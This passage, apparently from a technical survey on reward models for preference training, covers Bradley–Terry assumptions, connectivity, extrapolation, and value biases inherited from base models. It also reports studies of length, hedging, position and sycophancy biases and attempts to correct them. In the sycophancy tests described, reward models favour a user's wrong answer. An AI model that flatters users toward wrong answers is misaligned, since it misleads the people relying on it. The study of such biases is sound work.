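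Pukdee and colleagues compared synthetic data generated from a true score with synthetic data that no score could fit. They constructed the data so that the theory predicted the same learned scores in both cases. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the theory's in both cases, but the average error in the predicted win rates was 2.8 percentage points when a true score existed and 6.6 when none did.

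Pukdee and colleagues also show that a Bradley–Terry score exists whenever the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt are independent draws from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The score is then

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)},$$

which measures how much more common a response is among the preferred responses than among the rejected ones. This fits data in which a strong model writes every preferred response and a weak model writes every rejected one. A perfectly trained reward model would then score how typical a text is of the strong model, including habits of style that have nothing to do with quality. So the Bradley–Terry assumption can be exactly true of the data while the score differs from the intended objective. The independence condition fails when the preferred response is an edited version of the rejected one, and in that case the Bradley–Terry model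 may be a poor fit.

### Margins and connectivity

Even when a true score exists, it is easier to learn from some data sets than from others. Pukdee and colleagues identify two reasons, one of which is the *margin*, the difference between two responses' true scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly.

The other is *connectivity*, which measures how well the training comparisons constrain the scores of the responses in the test. Consider two candidate scores $f$ and $g$, and write $\Delta f$ for the difference that $f$ assigns to a pair. Connectivity is

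$$\lambda=\inf_{f,g}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\tilde P}\big[(\Delta f-\Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f-g)},$$

where $Q$ is the distribution of test responses and the variance is taken among responses to the same prompt. The value is low if two scores can nearly agree on the training comparisons and still differ widely on the test responses. The bound on the estimation error is proportional to $1/\lambda$.

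In the toy case, the scores $C$ (correctness) and $L$ (length) agree on every training pair but not on all responses, so connectivity is zero and the bound on the error is infinite. Suppose the possible scores are weighted sums of $C$ and $L$, and the test covers all four kinds of response equally. If one training pair in a thousand compares a correct short response with an incorrect long one, connectivity rises to 0.008. If half of the pairs do, connectivity is 4 and the bound is 500 times smaller.

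Pukdee and colleagues also measured both quantities on real data. They trained four reward models, each a scoring layer on top of a frozen language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 10,000 pairs from a different data set for each. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF emphasize safety, SHP draws on votes for Reddit comments, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. All four models then ranked the same test pairs from UltraFeedback.

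| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP gave higher accuracy than both safety data sets despite its smaller margins, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, with the largest margins but lower connectivity than SHP. The pattern is not exact, since PKU-SafeRLHF has about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and slightly higher accuracy. Four data sets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of other differences between the data sets. The test labels came from another reward model, so accuracy here means agreement with that model, not with people.

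Connectivity can be calculated without knowing the true score, so it is a useful check before training. In synthetic experiments, low connectivity reliably predicted poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The calculation also requires choosing a test distribution, which for a reward model means anticipating what the optimized policy will write.

### Scores far from the data

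The comparison loss doesn't limit the scores of responses unlike any in the training data, so the architecture matters most for those responses. Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function that leaves positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is *piecewise linear*, meaning that it divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight path away from the data eventually enters a region that it never leaves. Within that region, the score at distance $t$ is $a+bt$, which goes to plus or minus infinity as $t$ grows unless $b$ is exactly zero. Leike and colleagues warned about this straight-line extrapolation.

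Suppose the training replies are between 100 and 300 words long and raters favour the longer ones, so that the score rises by 0.01 per word. The longest replies score 2 points higher than the shortest, so they win 88% of the time. If the score keeps rising at this rate, a 3,000-word reply scores 27 points higher than a 300-word one. The reward model would then predict that raters prefer the longer reply with odds of more than 500 billion to one, although no rater has seen a reply of that length and most might find it tedious.

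Developers can clip the score to a fixed range, as Huang and colleagues do to keep training stable. This replaces the assumption that the trend continues forever with the assumption that it stops at the limit, beyond which all responses get the same score. Many language models also rescale their last internal representation to a roughly fixed size before the scoring layer, which keeps the scores of a reward model built on one within a finite range. Its scores for unfamiliar text can still be wrong by as much as that range allows.

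### Judging a clip by its rewards or by its decisions

In robotics and games, raters often compare short clips of behaviour, and the reward model scores every step. Most methods assume that raters tend to prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards, called its *partial return*. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip $\sigma$ is

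$$\text{regret}(\sigma)=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that anyone could still collect from situation $s$.

For example, suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal four steps away. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the goal, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so if raters judge partial return, as is usually assumed, they choose between the clips at random. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so if raters judge regret, they prefer the first 98% of the time.

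Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited judgements of regret are always enough to identify the best policies, because a clip has zero regret exactly when every decision in it is optimal. Judgements of partial return may not be enough. If an agent gained one point per step until it reached its goal, instead of losing one, raters who add up rewards would compare clips of equal length exactly as before, but the best policy would be to avoid the goal forever. Adding a constant to a reward model's scores is harmless when it applies equally to all replies to a prompt, but here adding a constant to each step's reward reverses the objective.

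The researchers tested the two assumptions on people recruited online, who learned to drive a delivery van around a grid and then compared clips of the van's behaviour. Removing participants who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to a person's actual choice was therefore 54% for partial return and 57% for regret. Regret fits better, but neither assumption predicts individual choices well.

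The choice of assumption mattered more when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret assumption led to near-optimal driving more often. With 180 or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, but some of the data came from a second round of collection intended only to help the partial-return model. Without that round, the partial-return model had done worse than driving at random. This evidence all comes from one small task whose rewards the participants had been taught. The regret assumption also requires raters to recognize good decisions, which may be harder in other tasks.

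For reward models that score complete replies to the same prompt, the two assumptions usually amount to the same thing, because both replies start from the same situation and nothing follows them. The assumptions can differ when raters compare unfinished work, such as the first hour of an agent's attempt at a long task.

### What comparisons cannot convey

Knox and colleagues give another example in which comparing outcomes is not enough to determine the best decision. A gamble wins some amount or loses 10 with equal probability, and the alternative is a certain 0. The gamble is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9. In both cases, a rater who always prefers the better outcome ranks the win first, the certain 0 second and the loss last. These comparisons give the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them, which the best decision depends on.

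*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) shows that the same problem arises without any gamble when a model cannot tell its prompts apart well enough to pick the best strategy for each. The table gives the value of each response in a version of their example with three prompts and three strategies.

| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
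| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, if it is a close second | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| C, if it is a distant second | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

C comes second on every prompt whether it is a close second or a distant one, so raters who never make mistakes give the same labels in both cases. A beats both B and C on two of the three prompts, and C beats B on two. These preferences contain no cycle, and a score fitted to them ranks A first, which is right if C is a distant second but wrong if it is a close one.

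Zhao and colleagues prove a general version, in which training determines which strategies from a fixed set $S$ a model uses for each prompt. For any pretrained model and any training method that uses only comparisons, there is an objective on which the result is worse than the best achievable model by a factor of order $\sqrt{|S|}$ or more. This holds even with unlimited, error-free comparisons, provided there are many more prompts than strategies. Like the no-free-lunch results, the theorem shows that every method has a bad case, but not how often such cases arise.

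The Bradley–Terry model assumes that how consistently raters prefer a response measures how strongly they prefer it. But consistency may only show how obvious a difference is. Raters might prefer a correct date to one that is a year off almost as consistently as they prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The two score differences would then be about the same size, though the second matters far more. Even if consistency depends on value, developers must know the exact relationship. Zhao and colleagues show that if the probability of winning is proportional to a response's value rather than to its exponential, the worst-case factor is of order $|S|$ or more.

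They suggest that this explains why training on preferences has done less for reasoning than for instruction-following. Backtracking to check earlier steps may be a strategy like C, which helps across many problems but looks unnecessary on any one problem where the direct approach worked. In their experiment on 50 problems, a language model rater compared two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and usually preferred the one without. They did not test whether human raters would do the same.

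A small number of numerical ratings can remove most of the loss. An existing voting rule gets within a constant factor of the best achievable result with a number of ratings that grows as $\log^2 |S|$. Raters could, for instance, flag especially bad responses or state how much better one response is than another. The ratings would have to reflect the intended objective, and a rater biased towards long answers when comparing them would probably have the same bias when rating them.

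## What the reward model inherits from its base model

Preference datasets are tiny compared with the text used to pretrain the base model. A set of 106,000 preference pairs, with each response cut off at 1,024 tokens, contains at most about 217 million tokens, while pretraining corpora contain trillions. The base model therefore acts much like a prior, making some ways of generalizing from the labels easy to learn and others hard.

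In the toy case of correct and long answers, the two starting weights alone determined the outcome of the comparison that no rater had seen. A real reward model inherits the representations that feed into its scoring layer, but it doesn't inherit weights like these, because the scoring layer is new and usually starts from small random values.

### How one label changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how training on one preference pair changes the score of a response outside the data. Let $h(x,y)$ be the base model's representation of a prompt and response, which is a list of numbers, and suppose that training changes only the scoring layer. One step of gradient descent then changes the score of any other response $\bar y$, to any prompt $\bar x$, by approximately

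$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y)=\eta\,g\,\big\langle h(\bar x,\bar y),\;h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big\rangle .$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $g$ is the probability the model currently assigns to the rejected response winning, and the angle brackets denote a dot product. The score of $\bar y$ rises if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. The words of $\bar y$ affect the result only through this representation, so the base model determines which responses' scores a label raises.

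For example, suppose two base models both represent the difference between the chosen and rejected responses as $(1, 0.5)$. The first represents the answer "freedom" as $(2,0)$ and "love" as $(0,2)$, so the label raises the score of "freedom" by $2\eta g$ and that of "love" by $\eta g$. The second swaps these two representations, so the label raises the score of "love" more. The label and the loss are the same for both models, and no rater compared the two words.

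If training changes the whole network, the formula gains further terms that depend on the architecture. Razin and colleagues therefore tested the idea on reward models with no frozen weights. Their prompts asked whether a language model agreed with a statement, with four ways of agreeing as the chosen responses and four ways of disagreeing as the rejected ones. The trained reward models then correctly ranked all the paraphrases in different words, presumably because the base models represent responses with similar meanings similarly.

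### Scoring every one-word answer

Scoring answers that a reward model's training data hardly cover can show what the model has inherited. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced *exhaustive token search* for this purpose in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. Sorting the scores gives each model's exact best and worst one-token answers without sampling.

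One developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The top answers in the Gemma-based model were variants of "love", along with "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". The top answer in the Llama-based model was "freedom", and "opportunity" and "discovery" also ranked high. The lowest-ranked answers were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based one.

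Both models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. The researchers suspect that such words are common in the rejected responses of safety data. If so, this fault comes from the labels, and the search alone can't distinguish such faults from those inherited from the base model.

A bias toward common words is more likely to be inherited. More common English words got higher scores in all ten models when the prompt asked for the best thing ever, and in seven when it asked for the worst. Positive words are also more common, which could explain part of this. After controlling for how positive each word was, the effect remained in two models for the best thing and eight for the worst. A reward model has no obvious reason to score common words higher, but a language model has a reason to give them higher probability.

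### Words of agency and words of communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, systematically tested the contrast between "love" and "freedom". They used psychologists' word lists for two broad dimensions of value. *Agency* covers individual goals, such as success, ability and freedom, and *communion* covers relationships, such as love, family and friendship. They wrote 54 versions of the prompt, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and scored the words with the same ten reward models.

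The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The difference was moderate, at 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's $d$). If both groups of ranks were normally distributed with equal spread, a random rank from the favoured group would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time.

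The Llama-based models favor agency words only relative to the Gemma-based models. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens for the Llama-based models included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

The reversal is important evidence because a model that merely favored some words would score them higher whatever the question. This seems to have happened with part of a second word list, which covered five moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority words higher than Gemma-based models did, both as the best thing and as the worst. Gemma-based models ranked loyalty and sanctity words higher on both questions. The difference clearly reversed only for care words, as it had for agency and communion words.

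It is less clear how much of the overall difference between reward models comes from the base model. In the 2025 data, sharing a base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked the whole vocabulary. When Christian and colleagues added the models' positions on the RewardBench leaderboard to the regression, the coefficient for the base model fell to 0.05, compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position. But three Gemma-based models of the same size took the top three places among the ten, and Llama-based models took the next six, so the regression can't cleanly separate base model, size and quality.

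The language models themselves provide better evidence. The 2026 study compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 agency and communion nouns as answers to the same prompts. Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern again reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing. This was true of both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions, so the difference existed before anyone trained a reward model on either.

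### One language model as a reward for another

A difference between two language models can itself be written as a reward. The usual objective for optimizing a policy, with its KL penalty of price $\beta$, has the exact solution

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

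where $c(x)$ is the arbitrary constant for each prompt. This is the *implicit reward*. If Gemma is $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and Llama is $\pi$, it is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Such a reward exists for any two models that give every response some probability, so the formula describes how they differ and is no evidence that anyone optimized one to produce the other.

The raw formula is hard to use because very unlikely tokens can have large log-ratios. Suppose Gemma gives "Love" a probability of 0.6 and Llama gives it 0.1. With $\beta=1$, the log-ratio is $-1.8$. A meaningless token whose probability rises from $10^{-12}$ in Gemma to $10^{-6}$ in Llama has a log-ratio of 13.8, though both models would almost never produce it. Christian and colleagues multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models, which gives $-0.63$ for "Love" and about 0.000007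 for the meaningless token.

A weighted implicit-reward score was tested on a copy of Gemma fine-tuned to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". It ranked those words among the highest, though one alternative did equally well. Applied to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, the score put "Freedom" at the top of more than 85,000 shared tokens and "Love" second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

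Developers also use the implicit reward for training in direct preference optimization (DPO). They put it into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of a scoring layer's output, so the language model learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards generalize differently from a scoring layer's outputs, even with the same base model, data and loss.

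In the experiment on agreeing and disagreeing, models with implicit rewards ranked the original responses perfectly but got only about 2% of the paraphrases right, far worse than chance. Training had raised the probability of particular words and so lowered that of other words with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues also prove that, with frozen representations and one-token responses, training never changes the difference in implicit reward between two tokens absent from the data.

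Implicit rewards do worse than a scoring layer in some settings, but when Razin and colleagues trained models on general chat and tested them on mathematics and code, implicit rewards did as well or better. So what a reward model inherits depends on how the score is computed as well as on the base model.

### How much preference data it takes

The ten public reward models differed in size, developer and training data, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and trained both with the same settings, preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. They used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork data set and drew sets of 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and repeated the exhaustive token search on the saved copies.

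On the Skywork data, the gap between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stabilized about a third of the way through training without ever closing. Each model moved towards the other. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy".

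The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did. Removing most of the gap between Gemma and Llama seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more. Reward models built on a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 3B, ranked communion words even higher than the Gemma-based ones did. Their gap did not narrow at all during training on the Skywork data, and it persisted on Unified Feedback even with 106,000 pairs.

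A large gap also remained between two public reward models, one based on Gemma and the other on Llama, that were trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Their developers added a penalty to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the bias. This result shows that a large data set doesn't guarantee convergence, but it doesn't establish whether the ordinary loss would have closed the gap with as much data.

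These experiments cover only one-word answers, while raters mostly judge longer replies. The 2025 study searched for longer high-scoring answers in a Gemma-based model and found similar oddities, such as low scores for code fragments, but it didn't test whether the difference between Gemma and Llama on agency and communion holds for longer answers. The controlled runs used models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, although the comparison of language models suggests that the difference may grow with model size.

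The researchers also trained with low-rank adaptation, which restricts how far the weights can move from the base model's. Full training might have closed the gap with fewer pairs. Even then, closing the gap would show only that the two models agree with each other, and they might still share a bias that the raters don't have.

The differences may persist in the systems that people use. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, studied policies instead of reward models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on two preference data sets with two methods, then asked them what a person should say about, for instance, a friend's bad cake. Using a psychological model of polite speech, they estimated how much weight each policy gave to being informative, being kind and appearing to be both.

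Most of the change happened in the first quarter of training. The preference data moved both base models but didn't make them converge. Qwen gave more weight to information than Llama did, whichever data and method the researchers used. The exception was the balance between information and kindness that a policy tried to project, which was about the same for all the policies trained against one shared reward model.

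Post-training can still change a language model's values a lot. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) used more than 43,000 questions, each setting two values against each other, to track the values of one open model, Olmo-3-7B, through training. The model's ranking of 265 values changed most during supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Safety-related values rose during supervised fine-tuning and fell again during DPO. These changes are compatible with inheritance from the base model, because two base models can both change a lot and still differ from each other. Many of the changes reflected how readily the model refused requests.

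### Useful concepts and preferences that no rater expressed

The accuracy of a reward model depends on its base model, which supports Leike and colleagues' hope that a capable system already has concepts close to the intended ones. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 language models on the same small set of preferences. Reward models built on the best base models scored 3% to 14% higher on RewardBench than those built on Llama 3 models of similar size.

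The base model's post-training also mattered. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 when the base was only pretrained and 84.2 when it had also had supervised fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came on safety and difficult chat comparisons. Training the base model further on preferences and on problems with checkable answers lowered the score to 80.2. *RewardBench 2* (2025) likewise found that abilities from post-training seem to carry over to the reward model.

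Training on preference labels can also damage useful representations. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trained strong models on preference labels from weaker ones. The strong models could do well on test pairs like those in training and still fail on other preference data sets. The paper gives evidence that fine-tuning pulled their representations towards features of the training source. A longer run that weakens an inherited bias might therefore also weaken useful inherited representations.

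The difference between Gemma and Llama shows that base models also supply preferences that no rater expressed. The labels were identical in the controlled runs, so they can't explain why one reward model scores "freedom" above "love" and the other does the reverse. If the designers don't care which word scores higher, both reward models add a preference to the intended objective, and a policy optimized on either would learn it.

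Comparing base models reveals only how they differ. It would miss a bias that all of them learned from similar web text, along with any useful concept they share. Higher scores for common words may be one such bias. Rankings from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher, suggest there may be another. On random pairs of the site's items, two reward models from the 2025 study would agree about 78% of the time, but a reward model and the site's ranking would agree only about 65% of the time. The visitors are not a representative sample, and the reward models could also agree because they learned from similar preference data.

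The same inherited tendency can help generalization in some cases and hurt it in others. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) tested reward models built on Meta's LLaMA under 69 changes between training and test data. The models generalized well even under extreme changes. They also tended to prefer text with low *perplexity*, which is text that a language model can easily predict. This partly explained their success, presumably because good answers are often predictable. But in carefully constructed cases, the models chose responses that resembled internet text over responses that followed the instructions.

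Benchmark accuracy can't separate the two kinds of inheritance. Ahrabian and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently made better reward models than Llama 3 models of similar size. The same two families ranked communion words higher in experiments by Christian and colleagues. A developer who chose a base model for its RewardBench score would therefore also, unintentionally, choose a reward model that ranks "love" above "freedom".

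A more informative experiment would train several base models on the same labels and test each resulting reward model on two sets of comparisons. The first set would be unfamiliar comparisons with verified answers, where useful concepts should help. The second would be comparisons on which the designers are indifferent, so any consistent preference must come from something other than the intended objective. Repeating both tests with different amounts of preference data would show whether the unwanted preferences fade before the useful concepts do.

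## Which feature is learned when several predict the labels

In the toy case, correctness and length predicted the labels equally well, and the linear score relied more on whichever feature the network represented more strongly. In a real reward model, pretraining largely sets these strengths. Researchers can estimate them before preference training and test afterwards which features raise the model's scores.

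### Extractability

The *extractability* of a feature is how easily a classifier can detect it in a pretrained network's internal representation. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) measured it by *minimum description length* (MDL), the number of bits needed to tell someone who already has the texts which of them have the feature.

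One way to calculate it is to have the sender and receiver train the same classifier on the labels sent so far, and use its predictions to encode later labels in fewer bits. Suppose there are 1,000 labels, half of them "yes". Each label takes one bit while the classifier is guessing, and 0.074 bits once it gives the right answer a probability of 95%. The total is about 167 bits if the classifier learns the feature after 100 labels, and about 537 if it needs 500. The feature with the smaller total is more extractable.

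Researchers studied this question before there were reward models for chatbots. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to classify sentences, using examples that fit a simple linguistic rule and a simple surface rule equally well. Pretraining could teach the model to prefer the linguistic rule, but only with a lot of text. In 2021 Charles Lovering and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tend to rely on features that are easier to extract from the pretrained model, even when those features predict the labels less well.

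Cruz and colleagues tested whether the same holds for reinforcement learning. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue film reviews. Positive continuations earned a high reward if the prompt had a target feature, and negative continuations did if it didn't. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 at the start of the review, and the spurious feature was the word "review" after the rating. In the ambiguous version of the training data, each prompt had both features or neither.

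The researchers then tested the policies on prompts with only one of the two features. Average reward was higher in tasks where the target feature was easier to extract than the spurious one, as the extractability hypothesis predicts. They also added training prompts that had the spurious feature without the target. When the target was easy to extract, policies handled such prompts well without seeing any in training. For harder targets, these prompts had to make up 1%, 5% or 50% of the training prompts, with 50% needed for the hardest target, in a task based on counting whitespace.

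The added evidence helped less on prompts with only the target feature, which never appeared in training. It clearly raised reward on these prompts only in the rating task. One reason may be that the evidence showed that the spurious feature isn't enough, but not that it's unnecessary, so the training data still fit two rules, "the target is present" and "both features are present".

These experiments used small models and one pair of features at a time, and left out runs in which training failed on the simplest prompts. They also tested policies, whereas a reward model learns from labels, so Lovering's result is more direct evidence about reward models. More recent work has studied reward models directly.

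### Target features and spoiler features

One can study what a reward model has learned by labelling the features of many texts and checking which features go with high scores. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) did this for HH-RLHF, a data set of 160,800 preference pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were *target features*, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted the reward model to learn. The other 17 were *spoiler features*, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which it might learn by accident.

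The researchers then regressed the scores on these labels, with a separate baseline for each prompt. They call a feature's coefficient its *imprint*. With other features equal, a reward model not yet trained on HH-RLHF scored harmless texts 0.85 points lower than harmful ones, and a version trained on it scored them 2.09 points higher. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Training therefore strengthened the imprint of harmlessness, a target feature, and weakened but did not remove that of eloquence, a spoiler feature.

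After training, the reward model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of the pairs. On 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the human label and the later one did not. Not all of these disagreements are errors by the reward model. On pairs that both versions got wrong, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human label only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs that both got right. It also rated the two responses as equally helpful and harmless in 73% of pairs, which suggests that many of the labels may be close to noise.

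An imprint is a correlation that depends on which features are included. Eloquent texts may also be better in ways that the 19 labels don't cover. Revel and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't find spoiler features systematically, and that some labels change depending on which language model assigns them.

### Controlled tests on five reward models

A controlled comparison avoids some of these problems by changing one feature and holding the rest fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran such tests on five reward models in *One Bias After Another*. Three models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and one from OpenAssistant, which built it on the older language model DeBERTa.

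To test the effect of length, they collected solutions to school mathematics problems. The correct ones averaged 171 words and the incorrect ones 184. A language model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. To test overconfidence, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer and measured how much accuracy fell. To test sycophancy, they used only questions that the reward model already got right, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

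| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Favours the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
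| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

Only DeBERTa had the familiar bias towards long answers. Its choices between short solutions were no better than chance, but it usually chose a correct solution if it was padded. The four newer models had the opposite bias, probably because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length. A person might also prefer a short correct solution to a padded one, but that wouldn't justify scoring a wrong solution above both.

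Accuracy also changed when the researchers moved the correct option through positions A to D in multiple-choice questions. On mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 28 points for DeBERTa and between 8 and 17 for the other models. DeBERTa did better when the correct option came last, and the newer models did better when it came first.

The last test, of writing style, measured how much more predictable a response was to each of ten language models than to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average strength of the correlation was only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The test doesn't hold quality fixed, so such text may just be better on average.

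Extractability helps to explain some of these results. Fein and colleagues trained classifiers to detect each feature in the reward models' final representations. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random text with the feature above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC for length was above 0.99 in all four newer models. The AUC for telling agreement with a wrong user from agreement with a right one was between 0.49 and 0.77. Length, an unwanted feature, is therefore much easier to extract than this distinction, which the designers care about.

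A feature's extractability doesn't determine how it affects the score. Length was least extractable in DeBERTa, at 0.84, yet DeBERTa relied on it most. In the newer models, length was almost perfectly extractable and lowered the score. The base model makes a feature available, and the preference data influence whether the scoring layer rewards or penalizes it.

### Removing a direction from the representation

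Fein and colleagues propose a correction they call *mechanistic reward shaping*, which doesn't require retraining. To correct for length, a developer first collects pairs of texts that differ in length but not in correctness. The developer averages the reward model's final representation $h$ over the long texts, subtracts the average over the short ones, and scales the result to length 1. This gives a direction $p$. Before scoring any new response, the developer then subtracts the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

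$$h' = h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p .$$

With $\alpha=1$ this removes the whole component, and a smaller $\alpha$ removes part of it.

Suppose $h$ has two numbers, one for correctness and one for length, and the score is their sum. If the direction is $p=(0,1)$, the correction removes length and leaves correctness unchanged. But the direction might be $p=(0.6,0.8)$, because the network represents the two features in overlapping ways. A correct short response, $h=(1,0)$, then scores 0.16 instead of 1, and an incorrect long one, $h=(0,1)$, scores −0.12 instead of 1. The correct response now scores higher than the incorrect long one, but its lead over an incorrect short response, which scores 0, has shrunk from 1 to 0.16.

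The correction worked well for length and hedging and partly for order. In the AllenAI model, accuracy with padded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy with short ones hardly changed. The average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from about 23 points to almost nothing. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed by at most 2.3 points in any model.

The correction removed DeBERTa's reliance on length but couldn't give it the ability to recognize correct solutions, which it seems to lack on these problems. Its accuracy with padded solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as with short ones.

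The correction for hedging also made the Skywork model based on Llama less likely to prefer a direct correct answer to a hedged one, although a direct answer is better when it is right. Among mathematics questions whose answers the model ranked correctly, it preferred the direct answer every time before the correction and 60% of the time after it. In one Skywork model, the correction also reduced the average reward gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 points to 5.2, with almost no change in accuracy. Benchmarks that only count correct rankings don't measure this change, but it matters in training because, with the usual KL penalty, dividing all rewards by four has the same effect as multiplying the penalty coefficient $\beta$ by four.

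In the test closest to actual use, each reward model picked the best of 64 responses. Average accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, and all of the gain came from DeBERTa. According to a judge that adjusts for length, four of the five models picked better responses to open-ended prompts than before, and the AllenAI model picked worse ones. The researchers derived a new length direction for these prompts instead of reusing the one from mathematics.

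The correction did not work for sycophancy. On mathematics questions, removing the direction for agreement in the AllenAI model made it give in to wrong suggestions more often, 89% of the time instead of 76%. It also made the model correct its own mistakes less often when given the right suggestion, 28% of the time instead of 96%. This is the expected result if the network represents agreement with wrong and right suggestions in nearly the same way.

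Fein and colleagues put style in the same resistant category, arguing that it is tied to content and varies with the prompt. Their figures don't clearly support this. Removing one direction reduced a classifier's AUC for style to about 0.54 in four of the five models, much as it did for length and hedging.

### Removing information about an attribute

The method of Li and colleagues, called DIR, works during training and isn't limited to a single direction. It uses *mutual information*, $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, whatever the form of the relationship. Let $\hat z$ be the reward model's prediction of which response wins, and $b$ a named attribute of the pair, such as which response is longer. The objective is

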